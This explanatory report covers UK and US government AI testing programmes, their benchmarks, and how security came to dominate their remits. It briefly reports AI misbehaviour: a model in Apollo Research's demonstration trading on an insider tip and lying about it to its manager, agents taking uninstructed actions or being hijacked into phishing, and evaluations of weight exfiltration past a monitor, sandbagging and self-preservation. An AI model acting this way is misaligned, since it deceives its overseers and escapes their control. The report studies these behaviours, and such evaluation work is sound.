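# What government AI testing programmes test: security risks and other safety concerns

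## What governments test, and what "safety" and "security" mean

A government evaluation programme is a public body's ongoing work to test AI models and report what they can do or how they behave. An evaluation is a test with a stated purpose, in which someone gives a model tasks under set conditions, scores the results and draws a conclusion from the score. The two best-known programmes are those of the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and a centre inside the United States' National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. The US centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and since autumn 2026 has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Both bodies concentrate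 on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the moment, and on a fairly short list of dangers, with cyber attack and biological weapons near the top.

Neither body is a regulator. A regulator can compel a company to hand over information, and can fine it or restrict its product. The European Union's AI Act takes this approach. It places legal duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models and calls the large-scale risks specific to those models "systemic risks". Leading AI companies work with the US centre voluntarily and receive support in evaluating their most capable models before release, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a recruitment page of December 2025. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reported that new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI let government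 evaluators test models before and after release, including in classified settings, and that the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations.

Companies also test their own models under frameworks they have written. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) describes one example. Among other tests, Amazon gave its model 1,273 biology questions and 408 chemistry questions from a public benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), and found scores in the usual range for frontier systems. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Academic groups write many benchmarks, but they usually have no access to unreleased models or classified intelligence, and no product decision depends on their results.

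In practice these kinds of testing run together. Companies borrow academic benchmarks, and governments commission companies to build new ones.

### One evaluation, step by step

DualChem, a chemistry benchmark published on 28 October 2026, is an example of the latter. Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing services to AI developers and governments, built it under a research agreement with the US centre, whose experts advised on its scope and question types. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) gives the company's account.

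An evaluation starts with a description of a threat. Here the threat is a person who asks a chatbot for help with laboratory work that could serve a legitimate experiment or a harmful one (such knowledge is usually called "dual-use"). Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the company asked the government which area of national security to begin with, and the government chose chemistry (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*).

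Evaluators cannot ask volunteers to make a chemical weapon, so they next look for a task that stands in for the threat. Scale had chemists write 600 questions on topics such as molecular design, synthesis and purification, and had evaluators with doctorates review them. Sehwag gave FedScoop the example of a question about how to synthesise a protein, because the same process could produce a good material or a bad one.

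The evaluator must then decide whether to test the model with its safeguards, which are the measures a developer adds to prevent misuse, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or filtering its output. Testing with safeguards shows what an ordinary user would encounter, while testing without them shows what someone who got round them could obtain. For this reason, as Edwards noted, developers frequently supply the US centre with models that have reduced safeguards or none. Scale reported how its models responded to risky questions, including whether they refused, which is informative only if the models still had some of their safeguards.

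Scale tested more than 30 models on DualChem. On average, they answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67%. Scale also tested people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, who scored about 32% on dual-use tasks by themselves and about 48% with help from a model. This gain measures uplift, which is how much better a person performs a task with a model than with other available help.

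The last step is to judge the risk, which the score alone does not determine. Fenkell holds that the government has to interpret the results and make the policy decisions. The judgement can depend on what the model is compared with. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's assessment of its own model, rates Beam's biological-weapons risk as "Limited" because the model adds next to nothing to what open-weight models, which anyone can download, already offer. An evaluator who compared Beam with a world without such models could reach a different verdict from the same scores.

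The DualChem results are decent evidence that current models know a good deal of laboratory chemistry with a possible harmful use, more than chemistry graduates working unaided, and that graduates do better with a model than without one. Sehwag calls this "a meaningful capability gap". The results are much weaker evidence about chemical weapons, because a weapon takes materials, equipment, practical skill, sufficient quantity and a means of delivery, and a written answer tests none of these directly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* similarly cautions that higher accuracy on WMDP's chemistry questions does not by itself demonstrate an operational capability. *SciHazard* (2026), which introduces a rival benchmark, argues that existing hazard tests mostly check factual recall and neglect scenarios that a wrongdoer could act on. DualChem's realistic questions only partly address that criticism.

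*NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (Jamison, 2026) describes a distinction that NIST now draws between a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions and its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The two can differ, and evaluators have to calculate them differently. A model's 67% on DualChem is its accuracy on a fixed set, while anyone worried about chemical misuse wants to know its accuracy on the wider population.

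The uplift result needs its own qualifications. Sehwag told FedScoop that the team wanted to know how much a novice could gain, yet the reported participants held chemistry degrees, so the result does not carry over easily to someone with no training, or to an expert. The baseline matters as well. FedScoop explains uplift as assistance beyond what the person already knows, which is a lower bar than assistance beyond what a search engine and a textbook would provide, and Sehwag's account does not specify what other help the unaided participants had. Methods here are unsettled: the US centre opened a draft guide for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), only on 24 November. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the term that US agencies adopted in their documents that autumn.)

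Scale built the test, ran it and reported the results, and it would like to build more. Fenkell said that the company could repeat the exercise "across any domains that they care about". Scale has, with good reason, kept the questions out of circulation, because models learn from widely distributed tests and their scores then mean little. As a result, outsiders cannot easily rerun the benchmark. None of this makes the figures wrong, but so far they come only from a company with a stake in such testing.

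### Four things a test can measure

DualChem combines several measurements that are easy to confuse, and much of the argument over what governments should test concerns which of these measurements a programme funds.

A capability is something a model can do when someone tries to get it to. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something harmful, whether or not it would in ordinary use. WMDP scores and DualChem's accuracy figures measure capability, as do the US centre's tests of whether models can find software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them.

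Safeguard tests measure whether the developer's protections hold. Scale AI built another such benchmark, FORTRESS, with over 1,010 hostile prompts on national security and public safety. These tests have to count both harmful answers and needless refusals, because a model that refuses everything is useless to an honest chemist. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 141 biology prompts for *RefusalBench*, in 47 sets of three. The prompts in each set share the same framing and differ only in biological risk, from benign to borderline to dual-use. The researchers argue that a plain refusal rate ranks models wrongly. In DualChem, models often identified a question as potentially dual-use and then answered it anyway, and Sehwag found only a weak connection between spotting a risk and refusing. A high capability score and a poor safeguards score are separate findings, and a developer can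 improve the safeguards without changing the model's capabilities.

A model's own tendencies, meaning what it does when nobody has asked for anything harmful, are a separate concern. They have become more pressing with agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision. A capability test would not distinguish between an agent that could break into a neighbouring computer but never does and one that breaks in because it is the quickest way to finish its task.

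Effects on users are the hardest to measure, because the evaluator needs human participants and often months. These effects include uplift, changes in what users believe, how emotionally dependent they become on a chatbot, and whether a tool treats them fairly. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Input on Draft AI Benchmark Evaluation Guidance*, reports NIST's view that automated benchmarks suit structured tasks with checkable answers and work less well when the evaluation also has to measure people. The US centre already does some work of this kind, and its recruitment page lists studies of how much AI raises workers' productivity and field tests of which systems users prefer. Those studies measure benefits and preferences, so harm to users would need a separate study. A review by NIST (2026) of how organisations monitor AI systems after release found repeated calls for more guidance on field studies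 and on tracking incidents.

### Safety, security and the border between them

In ordinary English, safety covers harm from any cause, while security covers harm that involves an adversary. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), a US advocacy group's commentary on the British change of name, notes that people speak of aviation safety when they worry that the aircraft may be faulty, and of airport security when they fear an attack. Chinese uses one word, *ānquán*, for both, so a Chinese text about AI *ānquán* may mean either or both.

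Governments also use "security" in a second sense. Their testing programmes use "security risks" to mean the risks they treat as matters of national security or serious crime, mainly cyber attacks and chemical or biological weapons. The contrasting category is social harms, which are harms to people or institutions from the ordinary use of AI, such as discrimination, false information, emotional dependence and loss of privacy. The two senses of "security" usually cover the same cases, but they differ often enough to cause trouble, as three examples show.

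A test that asks a chatbot how to make a pathogen more transmissible concerns both security and safety. The user could be hostile and the threat to the public is grave, but a model that recognises a dangerous request and answers it also has a product fault, because it has failed to do something its developer intended. The user need not be an adversary, since a doctoral student might ask the same question. A contributor to the online discussion *It's time we took chem out of chem bio* says that safety and security increasingly overlap for most chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The same contributor agrees that biological threats differ importantly from chemical ones, because a pathogen can spread from person to person, while the harm from most chemicals depends on how much someone makes and releases. A model that scores equally well on biology and chemistry tests therefore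 need not be equally dangerous in both fields.

A hiring tool that marks down older applicants involves no attacker, and most people would call it a safety problem or a matter for discrimination law. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that serves the US intelligence agencies, makes a similar distinction in a set of slides, which list discrimination under "unintentional" AI incidents and data poisoning (corrupting the material from which a model learns) under "intentional" ones. But an attacker could cause the same rejections by poisoning the hiring tool's training data. A test of the tool's outputs would detect the bias in both cases but would not show whether it was intentional. Security programmes can also cover other kinds of bias, since the US centre's list of work includes measuring "foreign political bias" in models.

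If a company tells an agent to tidy up its accounts and the agent, unprompted, moves money to an outside party, no human has attacked anyone. In-Q-Tel's scheme classes this as an "unauthorized decision" and places it on the unintentional side, next to discrimination. US security agencies nonetheless treat such events as part of their work. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary practices for what they call a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident. The agencies' definition also depends on who gave the instruction.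 If an attacker had planted hidden text that steered the agent into making the payment, the agencies would count the action as instructed, and the event would not be a control incident on that ground.

Control incidents are minor cases of a broader concern, loss of control, in which an AI system acts against or outside its operators' instructions in ways they cannot readily stop. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term for failures of human oversight over an autonomous, general-purpose system, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Whether loss of control belongs with safety or security is disputed. The Center for AI Policy treats it as the safety problem that a security agenda would miss, and compares a programme that looks only at misuse to an inspector who checks the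 pilot and ignores the aircraft. The agencies' October document suggests that it belongs with security, since two of the three publishers are security bodies and the incidents it covers do not require an adversary. Settling the matter by defining the labels would be circular, so the risk areas that programmes name are a better guide than the words in their titles.

### The main programmes and the risk areas they name

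The British entry in the table relies on the Center for AI Policy's summary, which a critic of the change wrote in the week it happened. The entry records the emphasis the institute announced and is not a full list of its tests. According to an incident-response guideline from Japan AISI, the Japanese counterpart of these bodies, existing frameworks for computer incidents do not handle well decisions whose reasons nobody can observe or abnormal behaviour that nobody can control.

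| Programme | Risk areas it names | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute (AISI) | Biological weapons, cyber attack, fraud, child sexual abuse; bias and freedom of speech are out of scope | Center for AI Policy, February 2025 |
| US centre (CAISSI) | Cyber, chemical and biological capabilities; attacks on AI systems themselves; foreign political bias | NIST, December 2025 |
| US centre with two security agencies | Agents taking significant uninstructed actions | National Law Review, on the practices of October 2026 |
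| Japan's institute | Unobservable decisions and uncontrollable behaviour, in guidance on incidents | Japan AISI |
| European Union | Systemic risks: large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models | The AI Act, which is law |

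## How the United Kingdom's programme came to focus on security

The UK institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a small team the government set up in 2023 to evaluate the most advanced models. That November, during an international summit at Bletchley Park, ministers turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute and kept Ian Hogarth as chair. According to the government's description, reported by the business news site BusinessCloud, the institute would test new models before and after release for risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely, which the government considered extreme but very unlikely.

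The summit that launched the institute had a narrower brief than the institute itself. Its scoping paper, *AI Safety Summit introduction* (2023), gave priority to misuse, such as help with biological or cyber attacks, and to loss of control. The organisers said they did not mean to minimise the wider risks to society, but noted that bodies such as the OECD and the Council of Europe were already working on other harms. People who later disagreed about the institute's original purpose could therefore each cite a document to support their view.

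### The founding remit

The institute's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), set out the institute's remit in a paper to Parliament, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. DSIT stated, "Both AI safety and security are in scope."

The department expected early evaluations to cover four areas:

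- Dual-use capabilities, meaning help with cyber crime, biology, chemistry, persuasion, large-scale disinformation and obtaining weapons.
- Societal impacts, among them psychological effects, loss of privacy, manipulation, biased outputs, systemic discrimination and damage to trust in institutions.
- System safety and security, chiefly whether a developer's safeguards withstand a determined attacker.
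- Loss of control, including a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt when people try to intervene. Evaluators might also track whether AI could help to build more powerful AI.

The department thought this list would probably grow, but it also gave reasons that favoured some items over others. It argued that only governments could run tests that touch national security, because such tests draw on very sensitive knowledge. For societal impacts, the institute would build on existing work at places such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies AI and society, and some of the testing would have to wait until people were using the models. The institute was also supposed to avoid duplicating others' work. The founding paper therefore offered some support for narrowing the remit later.

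### What the institute first tested

The AI Safety Institute (2024) published its first testing plan, *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, on 9 February 2024. The plan kept societal impacts, safeguards and autonomous systems, but reduced misuse to two workstreams, one on chemical and biological capabilities and one on cyber attack. It no longer listed disinformation under misuse, and it moved persuasion and deception to autonomous systems, as things a model might do on its own.

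The AI Safety Institute focused on security partly because its capacity was limited. It then had about two dozen researchers and could not test every model that companies released. It chose risks that it judged both significant and plausible, and on which it or a partner had expertise. In a progress report from the same period, the institute said it hoped to have 50 to 60 technical staff by the end of the year. It still planned to work on societal impacts, and announced in the same report that Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, would lead that work.

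The plan also described demonstrations from the Bletchley summit. For one on misuse, the institute asked a series of language models 101 microbiology questions, and accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. For one on autonomy, its partner Apollo Research put a model in charge of a fictional company's share portfolio and gave it an illegal insider tip. The model traded on the tip 70% of the time and often lied about it when its manager asked.

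The remaining case study was about bias. Staff repeated an academic study of image generators with newer models and found that the pictures had improved but the stereotypes persisted. They then designed a test in which a model acted as a teenager's friend and recommended a career. They varied the teenager's sex and the parents' occupations, which stood in for social class. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, one model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4% of the time. When the parents were less affluent, it recommended diplomat 13% of the time and historian 74%. The researchers chose careers because the two recommendations would lead to different earnings, so the bias had a concrete cost to the user.

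These figures come from a single example, and the institute cautioned that the summit demonstrations were meant to show policymakers the state of the field and were not robust evaluations. The figures still show that the institute was designing and publishing tests for discrimination three months after its launch. It also announced that its next studies of societal impacts would focus instead on psychological effects and on what people come to believe, in settings closer to real use.

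### The renaming

A Labour government took office in July 2024. On 14 February 2025 its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons committee that scrutinised his department.

Kyle wrote in the letter that the new name better reflected a focus on serious risks "with security implications". He named chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and said the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly increased over the previous 18 months. He also thought the change matched what the public expected of such a body. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on crimes that threatened British citizens. Kyle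 placed the institute among defence and security organisations, including the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre.

Kyle then told Onwurah that the institute would not focus on "issues such as bias or freedom of speech", which his department was handling through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance. The challenge supports the development of remedies for bias and discrimination, and he described the assurance work as ensuring that the economy adopts AI safely and responsibly. He did not describe either as testing frontier models, so at least on his account neither directly replaced something like the career-advice test.

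The words "such as" leave it unclear what else was excluded. Kyle did not mention privacy, emotional dependence or the effect of chatbots on what people believe, all of which fell under the original societal impacts heading or close to it. He did rule out freedom of speech, although it had not been among the institute's founding evaluation priorities.

Two other parts of the letter do not fit easily with a narrow reading of "security". Kyle told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from anywhere, whether or not their developers released them openly. In a written statement to the Commons the same day (Parallel Parliament, 2025), he credited US companies with leading on security risks but insisted that Britain scrutinise models from every jurisdiction. He closed the letter with a warning from the 2025 International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist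 Yoshua Bengio. Without people directing AI systems, the danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users, and the country must not ignore it. The Center for AI Policy had worried that a security agenda would overlook this risk. Kyle's letter shows that ministers had not forgotten loss of control, although he named no team and set out no new work for it.

### Whether the work changed

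When Kyle announced the institute's new name, he said its work "won't change". Hogarth said its focus had been on security from the start. Both claims are partly right, and the earlier documents show fairly specifically where they are wrong.

The summit's scoping paper, the founding argument that only governments can test for threats to national security, and the two misuse workstreams of February 2024 support Hogarth if he meant that security came first. The record does not support him if he meant that security was the whole job, because the government's launch announcement mentioned bias, the founding paper had a separate heading for societal impacts, and the institute appointed a research director to lead that work.

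Kyle's claim holds for cyber attacks, chemical and biological weapons, and autonomous systems, which appear in much the same form before and after the renaming. The claim is hard to reconcile with what his own letter says about bias. The body published a new test for discrimination one year and was told the next year not to focus on bias, so its work did change, though perhaps only slightly, since its researchers were already turning towards psychological effects. The documents record scope and intentions but do not show how many staff worked on bias or how many stopped.

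| Risk | Founding paper, November 2023 | Testing plan, February 2024 | Kyle's letter, February 2025 | Research agenda, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical and biological misuse | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with details withheld |
| Fraud and other crime | Cyber crime only | No separate heading | Yes, with a new team | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes, under autonomous systems | In the closing passage | Yes, under autonomous systems |
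| Manipulation and psychological effects | Yes | Yes | No mention | Yes |
| Bias and discrimination | Yes | Yes, with published tests | Outside the focus | Not among the six areas |
| Privacy | Yes | No mention | No mention | Not among the six areas |

### The research agenda of May 2025

Three months after the letter, the AI Security Institute published a much fuller list in *Our Research Agenda*, which divides the institute's work on specific risks into six areas: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. Other teams work on methods that apply to all six, such as safeguard testing and the statistics of evaluation.

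By then the cyber team had built more than 80 automated tests. It supplements them with "expert probing", in which security and AI specialists work on a model together, because automated tests often underestimate how much a skilled attacker could get out of the model. The dual-use science work covers chemistry and biology, and the institute withholds its details.

The new team in Kyle's letter worked on criminal misuse. One of its tests sends models many requests for help with crime, such as how to embezzle from an employer without the auditors noticing, and a second model grades each reply as a refusal, an insubstantial answer or a substantial one. This is a safeguard test, and the institute acknowledged that it covered only text, single exchanges and the model's willingness to comply. The institute planned to measure uplift by comparing people who use a model with people who use an internet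 search. The agenda lists child sexual abuse material, which Kyle had named among the main risks, as an emerging area that the institute was still exploring.

The letter closes with the autonomous systems team, which had written 50 tasks that test parts of what a model would need to copy itself across the internet. In one, the model must smuggle out a copy of an AI model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) while completing a legitimate job, without a monitoring model noticing. The team also planned to study models' tendencies, including whether they try to preserve themselves, get round controls or "sandbag" (deliberately underperform in a test). Sandbagging could make any of the programme's other results unreliable, because a model might recognise an evaluation and hide an ability. A model might also misbehave so rarely that a small sample of trials would miss it.

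The last two areas are not security risks in the narrow sense. Societal resilience, which the institute described as new for 2025, covers the effects of AI spreading through an economy. The institute's listed risks include people relying too heavily on AI, unreliable outputs that damage health, labour market disruption, and market instability caused by many interacting AI agents. Unlike in a weapons evaluation, researchers would gather data on how organisations use AI and conduct interviews and field observations. They would pay special attention to sectors where people encounter AI without being able to control or consent to it.

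The human influence team runs laboratory studies with volunteers. It examines deliberate persuasion, one-sided emotional attachment to chatbots, and subtle steering of users for commercial or political ends. In one study, a player chats with another player to work out their gender. The second player has been told either to be honest or to lie, and an AI system can take either part. The team also planned to study whether advice from AI on health, relationships or careers leaves people better or worse off. The 2024 bias test had also covered career advice, but it measured whether a model treated rich and poor teenagers differently.

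The institute partly connects both areas to security. Societal resilience includes the risk of embedding AI in critical national infrastructure, and the human influence team's findings inform work on attackers who trick employees into giving them access. The institute also treats a model's ability to deceive people as a step towards loss of control. But despite its name, it has these teams study social harms that involve no attacker or crime, such as lonely users' attachment to chatbots and shifts in the labour market.

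The institute's agenda states its main criterion for choosing risks in two ways. Its general approach gives priority to risks that could cause severe and widespread harm *or* threaten national security, but its introduction to the six areas asks for both. Emotional dependence on a large scale could meet the first version but would be hard to justify under the second. The institute also looks for risks that the most advanced capabilities make worse and for solutions that a government body is best placed to deliver. The agenda does not explain whether bias would meet any of these criteria.

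### The remit in late 2026

The six areas remained the institute's published research priorities in late 2026, but it had also begun to publish more general findings. According to Computer Weekly, the institute hoped its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* would be the first of many, and presented it as evidence for decision-makers, without policy recommendations. On loss of control, the institute reported early signs of capabilities linked to autonomy, but only in tightly controlled experiments, and said that no model it tested had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour.

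The institute's legal position had hardly changed. The Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* records a promise, made before the institute was renamed, to put it on a statutory footing. In October 2025 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, still described the arrangement as voluntary in *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2025), a written answer to Parliament which reported that the institute had tested more than 30 models since its founding. After agents crossed boundaries during cyber evaluations in the summer of 2026, Narayan defended voluntary testing but would not rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). That October, ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported that the institute had "once again" received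 access to major US models before release. The phrase suggests that access had been interrupted, which is a risk for any programme that depends on companies' goodwill.

On 14 September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. The committee's main concerns were discrimination, privacy and the difficulty of challenging a decision made with AI. According to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*, it also noted an apparent shift from safety to narrower security concerns, intended to encourage innovation. In its press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, the committee complained that existing law applies mainly when someone uses an AI system, and that regulators lack the power to test systems before release or to block their release. The other programmes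 that Kyle said were dealing with bias offer money for remedies and guidance on adoption, which do not give anybody the power to examine a model in advance. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, told the committee that the privacy problems were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation".

According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, the committee wanted the institute to have a basis in statute and developers of powerful models to be obliged to submit new ones for testing. It also wanted a new, independent oversight body that would test AI systems itself, approve high-risk uses in advance and order unacceptable products off the market. Neither the summary nor the press release mentions a request that the institute resume testing for bias. The new body would be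 mostly responsible for discrimination, so the proposals could leave the institute's focus on security largely unchanged and have the new body cover the concerns it leaves out.

The government had made no commitments by the deadline for its reply, according to *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the campaign group Privacy International's account of its evidence to the inquiry. A Commons committee then proposed a similar division of labour in its report *Guardrails for Growth*. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, the institute would supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the rules, according to the Society for Computers & Law's summary, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

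Meanwhile loss of control, which Kyle's letter had raised in its last paragraph, had moved to the top of the government's agenda. On 29 November 2026 the institute's directors briefed the prime minister on the growing risks, in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes their view that AI systems improving themselves without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". They were "highly uncertain" but believed that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also said there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. This is expert judgement about a trend, and it expresses more concern than the findings in the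 *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

In response, Burnham gave the institute the task of publishing details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. This is to prepare for a "Manchester Compact" that he wants other governments to agree during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* calls the compact an agreement on AI safety. Ministers had removed the word "safety" from the institute's name 21 months earlier. The compact's four proposed guardrails cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors. Discrimination and privacy are not among them.

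## How the United States' programme came to focus on security

Britain's institute took its new direction from one minister's letter. In the United States, the shift came largely through executive orders, written directions from the president to federal agencies. These orders need no vote in Congress and a later president can revoke them, so the priorities of a testing programme that depends on them can change quickly.

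President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 30 October 2023. It combined security testing with measures on civil rights and consumer protection. His administration also set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST, and Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST access to their major new models before and after release. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing and left out other frontier companies. The institute nevertheless published accounts of some tests, including joint ones with its British counterpart.

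The institute was leaning towards security before Biden left office. In November 2024 it formed the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, in which it worked with the defence, energy and homeland security departments, among others, on dangers such as cyber attack and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. TRAINS is a sign of the institute's priorities, but it did not replace the government's other testing, and NIST was still testing for wider harms that autumn.

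NIST and Humane Intelligence, a company that evaluates AI systems, held one such test in October 2024 at a computer security conference in Arlington, Virginia. It was a two-day "red-teaming" exercise, in which people try to make a system fail. According to MPost's *NIST's Unpublished AI Risk Study Remains Shelved Amid Administrative Change* (2025), the participants found 139 new ways to make the systems fail. They tested Meta's language model Llama, a generator of video avatars and two other products, and got them to produce false information and private data and to help plan cyber attacks. The participants used a NIST list of risks that also included emotional dependence on AI.

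NIST finished its report on the exercise near the end of Biden's term but had not published it by August 2025. According to MPost, NIST held back this report and several others because they might conflict with the new administration's policy. This account is plausible but secondhand, and Biden's officials had not published the report before they left either. On this evidence, the Biden administration gave security a growing place within a broad programme, and most of the cuts came later.

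### The mandate of June 2025

Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. In June his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and his department gave it a new list of duties. SSTI, a US non-profit that follows innovation policy, reproduced the list at the time. The list on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* in November 2026 was almost the same, apart from the new name for the technology.

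Under this mandate, the centre leads unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It compares American systems with those of adversaries, tracks the adoption of foreign systems, and looks for back doors, covert behaviour and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' products. It is also the industry's main government contact for testing, and it helps companies develop voluntary standards. It develops evaluation methods and carries out evaluations with other parts of the government, including the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies.

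The centre must also represent US interests abroad, which includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and helping to ensure US dominance of international standards. It therefore evaluates American companies' products while also defending those companies against foreign rules, which is unusual for a testing body. A foreign regulator would have reason to keep this in mind when reading the centre's findings on American models, although it does not show that the centre has softened any test.

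The mandate does not mention bias, discrimination, privacy or emotional dependence. It does not mention loss of control either, unless covert behaviour in an adversary's system counts. It introduces its examples with "such as", which allows for some others, and NIST has since gone beyond them, notably in the guidance on control incidents that it published with two security agencies in October 2026.

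The mandate's condition that a capability may pose a risk to national security better explains why bias is missing than the word "demonstrable" does, because the UK institute's career-advice test had already demonstrated bias in early 2024.

The administration's AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. According to MPost, the plan recommended removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. Testers often take their categories from such guides, as the participants in Arlington did, so a risk removed from the framework is easier to overlook. The plan also proposed that NIST and other agencies organise a hackathon to test AI systems for transparency, user control and security flaws, similar to the exercise whose results NIST had not published.

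The centre did a good deal of work that was less political than its mandate. NIST's list of its publications up to June 2026 includes guidance on the statistics of evaluation, a review of how organisations monitor AI after release, and an agreement to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, evaluate AI before agencies buy it. Evaluators could use methods like these to test for social harms as well as weapons risks.

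### Evaluations of Chinese models

The Action Plan also directed the centre to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the centre's evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, released on 30 September 2025. The centre compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, including public ones and others it had built with universities and federal agencies.

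Part of the evaluation was an ordinary product comparison between American and DeepSeek models. The largest performance gap was in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more than the best DeepSeek model. One American model also cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance.

The centre then tested how well the models withstood attack. In one test, it gave agents malicious instructions designed to divert them from the user's task. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow the malicious instructions than agents based on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. In another test, the centre used a common "jailbreaking" technique to get round the models' refusals. The same DeepSeek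 model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

The centre also measured political content and found that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. False information is normally a social harm, and two months earlier the Action Plan that ordered the evaluation had recommended removing misinformation from NIST's framework. So the US programme still tests for some false information, at least when it comes from a rival state's models and officials can treat it as foreign influence.

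The four-to-one ratio is hard to interpret without knowing how often each group of models repeated such narratives. A test built around one party's claims also cannot detect when an American model repeats propaganda from another source.

Lutnick said the evaluation showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted", a conclusion that suits an agency responsible for promoting American technology. The hijacking and jailbreaking results are still fairly good evidence that those DeepSeek models had weak safeguards, because the gaps are very large and outsiders can download the models and run similar tests. The political measure depends much more on how the centre chose and graded the narratives.

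### Executive Order 14409

In the spring of 2026 the administration became more worried about American models, especially Anthropic's Mythos, which could carry out cyber attacks. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, in April, four days into the job, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic.

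In May the centre announced its testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. White House officials told the centre to take the announcement down while they completed an executive order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report syndicated in the Hindustan Times. The announcement's removal does not show that the agreements lapsed.

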